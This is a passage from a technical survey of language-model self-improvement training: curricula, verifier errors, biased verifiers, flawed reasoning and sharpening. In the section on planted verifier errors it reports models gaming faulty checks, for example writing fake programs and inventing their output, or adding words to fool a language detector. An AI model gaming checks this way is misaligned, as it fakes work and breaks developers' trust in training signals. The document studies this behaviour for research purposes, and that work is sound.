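A related approach generates new problems close to those the model can already solve. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses a loop that derives new theorems from the current ones and discards any with a pass rate below a threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, the loop has a proof of every remaining theorem at the end of each round, with high probability.

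### When easy-to-hard ordering helps

Developers often have questions of several difficulty levels and can choose the order in which to train on them. Liu and colleagues compare two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One trains on a single difficulty level in each round, from easiest to hardest, and the other trains on an even mixture of all levels in every round. They evaluate both final models on the even mixture.

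The easy-to-hard schedule improves the first round because a weak model gets more accepted answers on easy questions, but each move to a harder level lowers the acceptance rate again. The steps between levels must therefore be large enough that the first level is noticeably easier than the mixture, and small enough that the model still gets plenty of accepted answers at the next level.

Liu and colleagues assume that accuracy at level i is between ((i + 1)/i)^β′ and ((i + 1)/i)^β times accuracy at level i + 1. They prove a higher lower bound for the easy-to-hard schedule than for the mixture if β′ is moderate, β is not much larger, and there are enough questions. The range of starting accuracies with a provable advantage shrinks abruptly near a critical number of questions.

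One limit of this theorem is that its guarantee can exceed 1. Suppose there are three levels, with the earlier values γ = 0.02, A = 0.1 and b = 0, exponents β′ and β both very close to 0.3, and a starting accuracy of 5% on the mixture. The guarantee is then about 0.57 on the easy level after one round, 0.83 on the medium level after two, and 0.86 on the hard level after three. Converting the last figure to the mixture multiplies it by about 1.17, which gives 1.01.

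An accuracy above 1 is impossible, so the assumptions cannot all hold for these values. A fixed ratio between levels limits accuracy on the hard level to at most 0.72, while the rest of the theory implies that accuracy moves towards 0.98 on every level. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing the competing effects than for predicting numerical values.

The experiments support moderate steps. In a graph shortest-path task, the benefit of ordering was usually largest with β′ between 0.2 and 0.5. When starting accuracy was between 35% and 55%, the ordered schedule typically began to perform better at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

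On DeepMind Mathematics, Liu and colleagues also tried schedules between strict ordering and an even mixture, which favoured one level in each round but kept some questions from the others. An intermediate schedule did best on nine of the ten exercise types they report. On one kind of addition and subtraction exercise, the best intermediate schedule beat the even mixture by 17.1 percentage points, while strict ordering beat it by 10.6. Strict ordering did 6.6 points worse than the mixture on finding the nearest integer to a root. Some of the other differences were within the margin of error, and the ten types exclude those where the schedule made little difference or the levels were too similar.

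### The older theory of gradual shifts

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020), an earlier paper on classifiers, also found that order matters, but for a different reason. It studied data that change slowly over time. A classifier learns from labelled examples of the first stage, then labels each later stage's examples in turn and retrains on its own labels. If each change is small, most of the new labels are right, even though the original classifier might fail completely on the final stage.

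Their theorem concerns linear classifiers with weights of length at most R, which aim to keep examples at a distance of at least 1/R from the boundary. Between stages, no example moves further than ρ, which must be less than 1/R. With unlimited unlabelled data, T shifts turn an initial loss of α₀ into at most:

[2/(1 − ρR)]^(T + 1) · α₀

The loss also penalises correct predictions that are too close to the boundary. Even for tiny shifts, the factor is about 2, so an initial loss of 1% gives a bound of 64% after five shifts. Kumar and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows exponentially. But if each class follows a spherical Gaussian distribution and the initial classifier is close to the best one, their idealised version of the method finds the best classifier at every stage.

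A correct verifier keeps the previous model's errors out of the training set, so a weak model only reduces the amount of data for the next round. In Liu and colleagues' map, which has no such verifier, the errors of one stage become training labels for the next and can multiply.

In tests on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, self-training on the images in order of rotation reached 87.9% accuracy on the most rotated digits. Training on all the unlabelled images together reached 38.0%, and self-training only on the most rotated ones reached 33.0%. For classifying gender in school portraits from 1905 to 1973, the corresponding figures were 83.8%, 78.9% and 76.9%. Even with 20,000 digits at each angle, accuracy was 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it.

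The kind of gradual change also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues mixed in a growing share of strongly rotated digits, with nothing at intermediate angles, self-training in order reached only 33.5%. The classifier could not label the new images correctly, even when there were few of them at first. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) likewise warns that large jumps between stages degrade the pseudo-labels. A verifier removes this obstacle because it can accept a correct answer to a hard question even without questions of intermediate difficulty. Gradually increasing the share of hard questions can then be a good schedule, as it was on DeepMind Mathematics, as long as the model sometimes solves them.

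### Saturation in recent systems

Several recent systems with automatic checks show the diminishing returns that the map suggests. The miniF2F figures given earlier for Gu and colleagues' proof-shortening loop rose by less in each round. *OptProver* (2026), which trains a model to prove theorems about optimisation, reports its largest gain in the first round and smaller ones later. *ImProver 2* (2026), which rewrites existing proofs, made most of its progress in two or three rounds, and later rounds brought no improvement or made results worse. *ImProver 2* trains on comparisons between better and worse proofs, so it is not an exact test of the theory.

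The causes appear to differ from the one in the map, where progress stops because n questions can supply only a limited number of accepted answers. *OptProver* points to the difficulty of the remaining problems, and *ImProver 2* suggests that the model had already learned the most common improvements. *HexIt* (2026), which trains a model to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks, found solutions for fewer new shapes in each round. One of its training runs peaked after three rounds, while another was still improving after five.

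The map gives every accepted answer the same value, so it cannot represent this loss of novelty. A model that solves 90% of its questions produces many accepted answers, but it may learn nothing from most of them, as with Yuan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter model. If a lack of new material causes the plateau, adding more questions of the same kind will improve the model less than the map implies, and developers need harder questions or more attempts at the unsolved ones.

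*OProver* (2026) shows that performance need not plateau early. It trains theorem provers that retrieve earlier proofs and use error messages to revise failed attempts, and it updates its collection of proofs along with the model. Its 8-billion-parameter model solved 79.5% of miniF2F problems within 32 attempts before the first round, then 86.2%, 87.0% and 91.8% after successive rounds. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 84.7% to 88.1% and then 93.3%, so it gained more in the second round than in the first. The map assumes a fixed number of questions per round and no help from earlier proofs, so it does not set a limit for such a system.

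## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers are less reliable than a proof checker. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks with unit tests as the verifier. Of 1,854 distinct program changes that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong by a conservative standard, and another 37.3% were unclear. The tests could also reject correct work in 74% of the tasks that no attempt had solved, compared with 20% of the tasks that some attempts had solved. Language models made these judgements, but human labels showed a similar contrast between unsolved and solved tasks (61% and 21%).

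A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. False negatives mainly reduce the amount of training data, although a task whose tests reject every correct solution will look impossible however good the model becomes. False positives put wrong answers into the training set, which the guarantees for a correct verifier rule out. The harm they do depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern.

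### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's errors *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if they depend on the question and the answer's content.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, so the odds of a correct answer are 0.25. A verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are random and independent each time. Under the ideal update, each round multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so they rise to 2.25 after one round and 20.25 after two.

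A second verifier accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model gives 5% of the time. It rejects the other 75% of answers. After one round, the correct answers have probability 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and the accepted wrong answer has probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The acceptance rate is now 1, so further rounds change nothing.

| Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
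|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 69% | 95% | 99.5% |
| One systematic error | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the start, the second verifier accepts only 6.25% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 10% for the first, and it has no false negatives. It also produces the better model after one round, but by then it accepts every wrong answer the model still gives.

More generally, after t exact rounds with the same verifier, the probability of an answer is proportional to:

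p(y | x) · r(x, y)^t

Here p is the starting model and r(x, y) is the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. In the long run, the model produces only the answers with the highest acceptance probability. If the second verifier accepted correct answers only 90% of the time, the odds of a correct answer over the wrong answer it accepts would start at 4 to 1 and fall by 10% each round, so the wrong answer would become more likely than a correct one in the fourteenth round.

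Systematic false negatives are less dangerous. A verifier that always rejects a particular correct solution trains the model to stop producing it, but accuracy does not suffer if the model also produces another correct solution that the verifier accepts.

### Errors planted in a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of verifier error by training two models with reinforcement learning to add decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, the models' accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. They then added one kind of error at a time.

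| Error added to the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Slower, but accuracy still rises |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

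When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. When English was banned, one model switched to Chinese, while the other added repeated English words that confused the language detector.

If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the ideal update cannot produce a collapse like the one with "python", because dividing by the acceptance rate never lowers a correct answer's probability. But the formula treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Writing fake programs is a single habit that works on every question, and it is probably much easier to learn than accurate addition.

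Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The result depended largely on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers with the phrase were more or less accurate than its other answers. Common phrases led to collapse if they accompanied worse answers and to a plateau if they accompanied better ones. Rare phrases that accompanied worse answers disappeared during training and did little harm.

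The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the final model's quality. Accepting approximate answers on only one side of the right answer caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to a worse final model, apparently because training pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

Errors that occur naturally can do less damage, as Chuyifei Zhang (2026) found for programming in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Some runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and others used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. On new exercises, models trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

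The original tests accepted 2,821 programs that failed the larger test sets. Zhang examined all of them and found that about 48% had real bugs. The rest were not confirmed errors, since the larger test sets have flaws of their own. But the rate of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training therefore seems to have selected existing errors without teaching the model to find new ones. These runs lasted 400 steps and used small models, so stronger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the weak tests.

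### One round with a biased verifier

A verifier can also be wrong by degrees. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this case in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a list of inputs x:

y = x · θ* + noise

The first model estimates the unknown coefficients θ* from a small set of real data. It then generates new values of y, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model fits the accepted values. The verifier has a centre θ_c, which is in effect its own estimate of the coefficients, and a radius r. It accepts a value if:

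|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The constant σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's *bias* is the distance between θ_c and θ*. A smaller radius makes the verifier more selective. Yi and colleagues assume that the true coefficients lie within the radius of θ_c, so the verifier is never grossly wrong.

Their analysis splits the problem into one-dimensional ones, which are easier to picture. Suppose we want to estimate an average from n₀ real measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error is 1/n₀. We then generate measurements around our estimate, discard those outside the verifier's interval, and average the n₁ that remain. The new expected squared error is approximately:

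m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₂/n₁

The constants describe measurements that are generated around the true average and kept only if they fall inside the interval. m₁ is the distance of their mean from the true average, m₂ is their variance, and m₃ measures their asymmetry. If the verifier is unbiased, m₁ and m₃ are zero. In that case, filtering reduces the error as long as n₁ is large enough, because m₂ is always below 1. A biased verifier adds m₁² to the error, which no amount of generated data can remove.

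The table applies this formula to an interval that extends one standard deviation on either side of the verifier's centre, with unlimited generated data.

| Expected squared error | 100 real measurements | 400 real measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| After one round, unbiased verifier | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| After one round, bias of 0.1 | 0.0059 | 0.0052 |
| After one round, bias of 0.2 | 0.0210 | 0.0203 |

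A verifier with a bias of 0.1 helps the model with 100 measurements but harms the one with 400. The better the starting model, the more accurate the verifier has to be to improve it.

### Repeated rounds lead to the verifier's centre

If the current estimate is z and the verifier accepts values between a and b, the next estimate, with unlimited data, is:

T(z) = z + E[Z | a − z ≤ Z ≤ b − z]

Z is a standard normal variable, and the second term is the average noise in the accepted values. If z is below the middle of the interval, the verifier rejects more low values than high ones and the estimate rises, while the estimate falls if z is above the middle. The slope of T is the variance of the accepted noise, which is at most 0.29 for the interval in the table, so each round reduces the distance to the middle to at most 29% of its previous value.

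This happens even if the model starts at the truth. With a bias of 0.1, a perfect estimate moves 0.071 towards the verifier's centre in the first round and eventually reaches it. For the model with 100 real measurements, the expected squared error falls from 0.010 to 0.006 after one round, rises to 0.008 after two, and eventually returns to 0.010.

For the full regression model with d coefficients and noise variance σ², Yi and colleagues prove that there is a constant ρ below 1 such that, after k rounds:

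E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + dσ² Σ ρ^(2(k − j) − 1)/n_j

The sum runs over j from 0 to k − 1, and n_j is the number of accepted values per direction in each round. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting model, which vanishes. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes if n_j grows without limit. The model then converges to θ_c, which equals the truth only if the verifier is unbiased.

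The radius affects only how fast the estimate converges to the middle of the interval. If the interval were twice as wide, the estimate's distance from the middle would shrink each round to at most 77% of its previous value. Without a verifier, T(z) = z, so the model isn't pulled toward any point and sampling errors can accumulate, which is one route to model collapse.

The result also depends on the model being unable to fit the accepted values exactly. Under the ideal update, the second model would generate only values inside the interval, so later rounds would change nothing. The regression model always adds fresh noise with the same variance, so the verifier rejects some values in every round. Language models probably fall between these cases, since they imitate accepted answers closely but not perfectly.

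Yi and colleagues prove that when a verifier only rejects values above some limit, and so has no centre, the estimate drifts downwards without bound. This drift resembles the one-sided errors in the decimal sums, although those runs used a different training method.

### Tests on images and summaries

Yi and colleagues also tried repeated filtering on models their theorem does not cover. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Their verifier was a network trained on up to 60,000 real images to estimate whether an image is real. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of generated images for each digit.

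They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better generators. The best filtered model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on less data, image quality plateaued earlier or declined. When the generator was first trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented a collapse but no longer improved FID, which fits the earlier calculation for a better starting model.

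The negative ELBO, a loss that reflects how well a generator accounts for real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, while FID continued to improve. After 50 rounds, the negative ELBO was about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The verifier tended to accept sharp, realistic digits and reject those that were harder to generate, so the model moved towards the digits it accepted, which only partly matched what a good generator needs to produce.

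For text, they fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model, on 12.5% of the news articles in XSUM, a summarisation dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with human-written summaries. The model's ROUGE-1 score rose at first and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. The improvement was modest, since all the scores stayed between roughly 0.14 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that filtering can help, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a biased verifier, because the filter and the test used the same measure.

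### Why another theory finds a sharp threshold

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for classifiers with two classes. Let e be the share of wrong labels before filtering, φ the probability that a correct label passes, and ψ the probability that a wrong one does. With unlimited data, one round gives a classifier that matches the best possible one if:

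e < φ/(φ + ψ)

Above this threshold, the classifier gets everything wrong. The error rate e is below the threshold when (1 − e)φ > eψ, which means that most of the accepted labels are correct. With the random verifier from the earlier example, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.1, so the threshold is 90%. If 80% of the labels are wrong at first, 31% of the accepted ones are still wrong, but the trained classifier makes no avoidable mistakes.

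This works because wrong labels cannot form a pattern the classifier could learn. In the limit that Feng and colleagues study, any two examples of the same class are about equally similar. Mislabelled examples are therefore no more similar to each other than to the rest of their class, and a linear classifier can only follow the majority. In the regression model, by contrast, the verifier's errors are all biased towards values near θ_c, so more data makes the model's error more consistent but not smaller.

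The threshold is also less clear with finite data. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues used a linear verifier whose direction was 15 degrees from the true one. Training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave better results than training on more. Perhaps larger samples let the classifier learn the verifier's bias as well as the correct boundary, though the simulation does not establish this.

They also trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Their verifier accepted every answer within 1% of the correct one and other answers with a fixed probability, so its errors were close to random. Without filtering, a model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the model that generated them, but with a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

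Filtering began to help when φ/(φ + ψ) reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the original model's error rate, but that rate was about 80%, so the agreement is loose. Improving on the original model is also a much weaker result than the theorem's perfect accuracy.

Their experiment on news summaries shows that a stronger model is not always a better verifier. A fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the Llama 2 model being trained, but using Llama 3's probabilities to choose among Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the good outputs of the model being trained from the bad ones, and skill at the task does not ensure that.

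### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Suppose a solution states that 9 × 5 = 50 but then gives the correct final answer of 45. A verifier that compares only final answers accepts it, and training makes the model more likely to produce both the false equation and the correct answer. In effect, such solutions are mislabeled as correct. Comparing final answers more carefully would not catch them, because their final answers are right.

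Several studies have measured how often solutions with correct answers contain flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to judge solutions from three other models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those with correct answers. The true share may be lower, because the paper also found that many models marked solutions as flawed for minor matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

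Stronger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions for which a baseline model's correct answers had all come from faulty reasoning. The share of correct answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the figures do not apply to ordinary questions.

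Whether repeated filtering removes a flawed method depends on how often the method gives the right answer. Suppose a model uses a sound method half the time and a flawed one the other half. The sound method is always right, while the flawed one is right on a quarter of the questions. On those questions, the check accepts both, so filtering never changes their ratio. But across all questions, the flawed method supplies only 20% of the accepted solutions. If the model learns one general habit from them, that share falls to about 6% in the next round. A flawed method that is right on 95% of the training questions would still supply 49% of accepted solutions after the first round, so the check would hardly discourage it.

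In reinforcement learning runs by Ding and colleagues, about 30% of the solutions with correct answers were flawed, and this share stayed about the same while accuracy rose. Most of these flaws may therefore usually lead to the right answer on the training questions, or be specific to particular questions.

The most direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from Xinyu Zhang's *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026). Zhang ran five rounds on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model and eight solutions per problem. One filter checked only the final answer. A stricter filter also recalculated the arithmetic, looked for contradictory intermediate values, and rejected impossible quantities such as a negative number of people. In the first round, the stricter filter discarded about 34% of the solutions with correct answers.

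| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Final answer only | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Final answer and reasoning | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

The answer-only filter was slightly better in the first round, but its gains stopped after the third. The stricter filter also did better on a set of harder problems from MATH that the model had not trained on, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% for the answer-only filter. This would be expected if some of the methods that the answer-only filter accepted work on GSM8K problems but fail elsewhere.

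However, 34% is a rough estimate of how many solutions were flawed. The stricter filter allowed up to a fifth of the equations it could read to be wrong, and if it could read no equations in a solution, it passed that solution's arithmetic. It could also reject sound reasoning, for example when a solution used the same name for two different quantities. Part of its advantage may come from keeping solutions with clearly written calculations, whether or not the ones it discarded were wrong.

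Flawed solutions can also be useful early in training. Ding and colleagues found them most often on questions that the model rarely answered correctly, where it may have few sound solutions to learn from. When they penalised flawed solutions from the start, accuracy on competition problems rose more slowly at first but ended higher. A strict filter may therefore leave a weak model with too little data.

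### Which errors a verifier can afford

The verifier's errors must not favour wrong answers that the model can learn to produce. For exact rounds on a single question, among the answers the model can produce, some correct answer must have a higher acceptance probability than every wrong one. Random errors meet this condition if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts is harmless if the model never produces it, but harmful if the model produces it even occasionally.

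With many questions, the condition also has to cover general habits, such as writing fake programs or leaving out steps. Checking the reasoning does not automatically prevent such habits. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was most confident about, and its progress stalled.

A verifier's error rate on the starting model's answers is therefore not enough, because training changes which answers the verifier sees. A check before training can still be useful if the errors are already present. Chuyifei Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives each exercise later contributed during training. But such a check would miss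 errors the model only learns to exploit later.

An accurate but expensive verifier can help even if developers use it only occasionally. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct verifier in one of every ten training steps largely removed the plateaus, though preventing the collapse with "python" required using it in every second step. In most cases, the models kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted all their answers, so only the steps with the correct verifier still influenced what the models learned.

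## Using the model's own probability as the filter

Developers without a verifier can filter answers by the probability the model assigns to each answer. Huang and colleagues call this *sharpening*. Developers sample N answers to each question from the model, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune the model on it. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends on the whole solution, including the reasoning.

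With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, one round moves all the probability for each question onto the model's most probable answer, and later rounds change nothing. So accuracy rises to 100% on questions where that answer is right and falls to 0% where it is wrong.

### Why the top answer can be hard to find

A model's most probable answer is much easier to score than to find. *Greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss it. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it never reaches the more probable answer that starts with B.

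Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. They construct a model whose most probable answer solves the max-cut problem, which is to split the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Sharpening does this search during training, so it can help without new information.

Greedy decoding always finds the model's most likely answer if that answer has a probability above one half. Every opening segment of the answer then also has a probability above one half, so the answer's next token is always more likely than any alternative. Training therefore only has to raise the top answer's probability above one half for greedy decoding to find it.

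### How many samples sharpening needs

Huang and colleagues call a model *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if it gives the starting model's top answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of questions. The difficulty of reaching this goal depends on the *coverage coefficient*:

C = average over questions of 1/p(y*(x) | x)

Here p is the starting model and y*(x) is its top answer to question x. C concerns this top answer, whether or not it is correct, while the sequence-level coverage that Rajaraman and colleagues use concerns an ideal model's solution.

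If the top answer to every question has a probability of 0.02, C is 50. The chance of missing that answer in N samples is 0.98^N, so seeing it with 95% probability takes 149 samples. Once the answer appears, it has the highest score and enters the training set.

A few questions can dominate the average. If the top answer has a probability of 0.5 on 99% of questions and one in a million on the rest, C is about 10,000, even though 99% of the questions need only two samples on average.

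Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that learns about the starting model only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities. For the hardest family of models, raising the top answer past one half on all but a share ε of questions takes at least this many samples, up to a constant:

C · ln|Π| / [ε² · (1 + ln(C/ε))]

As before, |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. Fine-tuning on the most probable of N samples needs at most the following number, again up to a constant, where ρ is the risk that the guarantee fails:

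C · ln(|Π|/ρ) · ln(1/δ) / (δε²)

For a fixed δ, the two agree apart from logarithmic factors, so no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

The ε² comes from two requirements. The number of questions must grow as 1/ε so that training generalises to new ones. The number of samples per question must grow as C/ε, because the top answer can be much rarer than average on some questions. By Markov's inequality, the top answer has a probability below 1/M on at most a fraction C/M of questions. With C = 50, keeping that fraction to 10% means allowing for probabilities as low as 1 in 500.

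Instead of fixing N, developers can sample adaptively, stopping once the number of samples is at least ln(2/δ) divided by the highest probability seen so far. With δ = 0.1, they stop after 6 samples if the most probable answer so far has a probability of 0.5, and after 150 if it has a probability of 0.02. By then, a more probable answer would almost certainly have appeared if one existed. The average number of samples per question is then proportional to C instead of C/ε. Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence on ε is the best possible for adaptive sampling.

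Exploration can remove the dependence on C. Huang and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning method that uses log p(y | x) as the reward and adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. The method can use the answers it has sampled to estimate which features make other answers probable, so it does not have to find the most probable answer by chance. For a simple class of models with d known features, the number of samples it needs grows polynomially in d, even when C grows exponentially.

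However, the method requires the top answer to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed factor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the example is stylised, because anyone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen it directly by rescaling them.

These training guarantees all assume that the model class contains the required target. Huang and colleagues give a two-token example where it does not, so no model in the class gives the top answer a probability above one half. Searching separately for each answer, without training, avoids this problem.

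### When the most probable solution is wrong

The theorems guarantee that training finds the model's most probable response, but not that this response is correct. Suppose ten derivations, each with probability 0.04, lead to the right answer, and one with probability 0.06 leads to a wrong one. The remaining 0.54 is spread across many rarer derivations with various wrong answers. The model is right 40% of the time, but its most probable derivation is wrong.

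| Samples per question | Chance of keeping a right derivation | Chance of keeping the 0.06 derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6% |
| 5 | 69% | 27% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% |

A small search helps because it discards the rare derivations, but a larger one usually finds the wrong derivation. With enough samples, choosing the most common final answer would give the right one, because its ten derivations have a total probability of 0.40, and no other final answer has a total near that.

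A gentler form of sharpening raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. As α grows, the log odds of a right answer change at this rate:

average of log p over right answers − average of log p over wrong answers

Both averages use the sharpened distribution. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the difference between them the *self-reward gap* and uses it to identify when more sharpening helps. If the remaining 0.54 in the example is spread over 540 derivations of probability 0.001 each, accuracy rises from 40% at α = 1 to 79% at α = 2, then falls to 66% at α = 4 and 28% at α = 8. The gap is positive at α = 1 because most wrong derivations are rare. It turns negative just above α = 2 because, by then, the 0.06 derivation holds most of the wrong answers' probability.

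The difference between probable derivations and probable final answers also matters in practice. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), a model solved 29.2% of MATH-500 problems with ordinary sampling and did no better when sampling from a power distribution over complete solutions, while majority voting reached 54.2%. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, the power distribution raised the score from 20.7% to 48.2%, while majority voting reached 39.0%. The order may have reversed because programs have no short final answer that many derivations share.

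### Experiments with sharpening

Huang and colleagues first tested the filter without any training. They drew up to 50 answers per question from several models and kept the most probable. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, but not in every combination. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases accuracy fell with more samples, either because the model was weak at the task or because the filter favoured short answers with too little reasoning. The filter favours short answers because each extra token lowers an answer's probability.

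They also tried dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, and choosing the most common final answer. Both generally improved results more than the raw probability did, although the theorems cover only the raw probability.

In four promising cases, they then fine-tuned models on the most probable of 50 answers. The table gives the gain in accuracy as a percentage of the starting model's accuracy with greedy decoding.

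| Model | Task | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These figures are probably optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose cases where the filter had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run. On GSM8K, accuracy varied widely during training and followed the log-probability less closely than on the other tasks. Mistral 7B got worse at first and spent about 90% of its training steps recovering.

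*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained models towards a power distribution instead of only the top answer. Single-attempt accuracy rose by up to 23.0 percentage points on MATH500 and 27.3 on GSM8K, compared with the untrained model at the same sampling temperature. The trained models' effective exponents were between 1.19 and 2.02, so the sharpening was mild.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports another failure of strong sharpening, in which accurate sampling from the power distribution sometimes produced extremely short answers. Keeping the best of N samples avoided this because it only approximates the power distribution. A more exact search can therefore make the results worse when the score is flawed.

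A model can also sharpen when nobody selects its answers. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) notes that training on exact samples from a model should leave it unchanged on average. The usual procedure instead leaves out the least probable tokens during sampling and trains on each answer more than once. Repeated training caused most of the sharpening in the paper's experiments, and the truncated sampling caused the rest. With both removed, the model's uncertainty about its own training answers stayed flat, though only one run tested this combination.

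### The solver-verifier gap

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round from a fixed starting model. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model changes over many rounds. In this paper's procedure, the model writes 16 answers and scores each one. The procedure discards low-scoring answers and, from the rest, adds the one with the highest average log-probability per token to the training set.

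*Solver uncertainty*, U_s, is the average of −log p over ordinary answers. *Verifier uncertainty*, U_v, is the same average over the selected answers. The gap between them is G = U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives learning:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α, β, k and b depend on the model and task, and α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the verifier. (This α is a learning rate, not the exponent from the power distribution.) The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and solver uncertainty approaches:

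U_s(0) − α/(α − β) · (G(0) − b/k)

For example, suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 100 and the verifier's at 80, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 2. The gap falls from 20 toward a limit of 2, and its distance from that limit halves about every 3.5 epochs (passes through the training questions). The solver's uncertainty ends at 73 and the verifier's at 71. For a given starting solver, a larger initial gap leads to a lower final uncertainty.

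On the training questions, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 13 percentage points on MATH and 26 on GSM8K. Exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty on these questions with R² above 0.9, but many smooth processes that level off would fit such curves, so this is only weak evidence that the gap causes the improvement.

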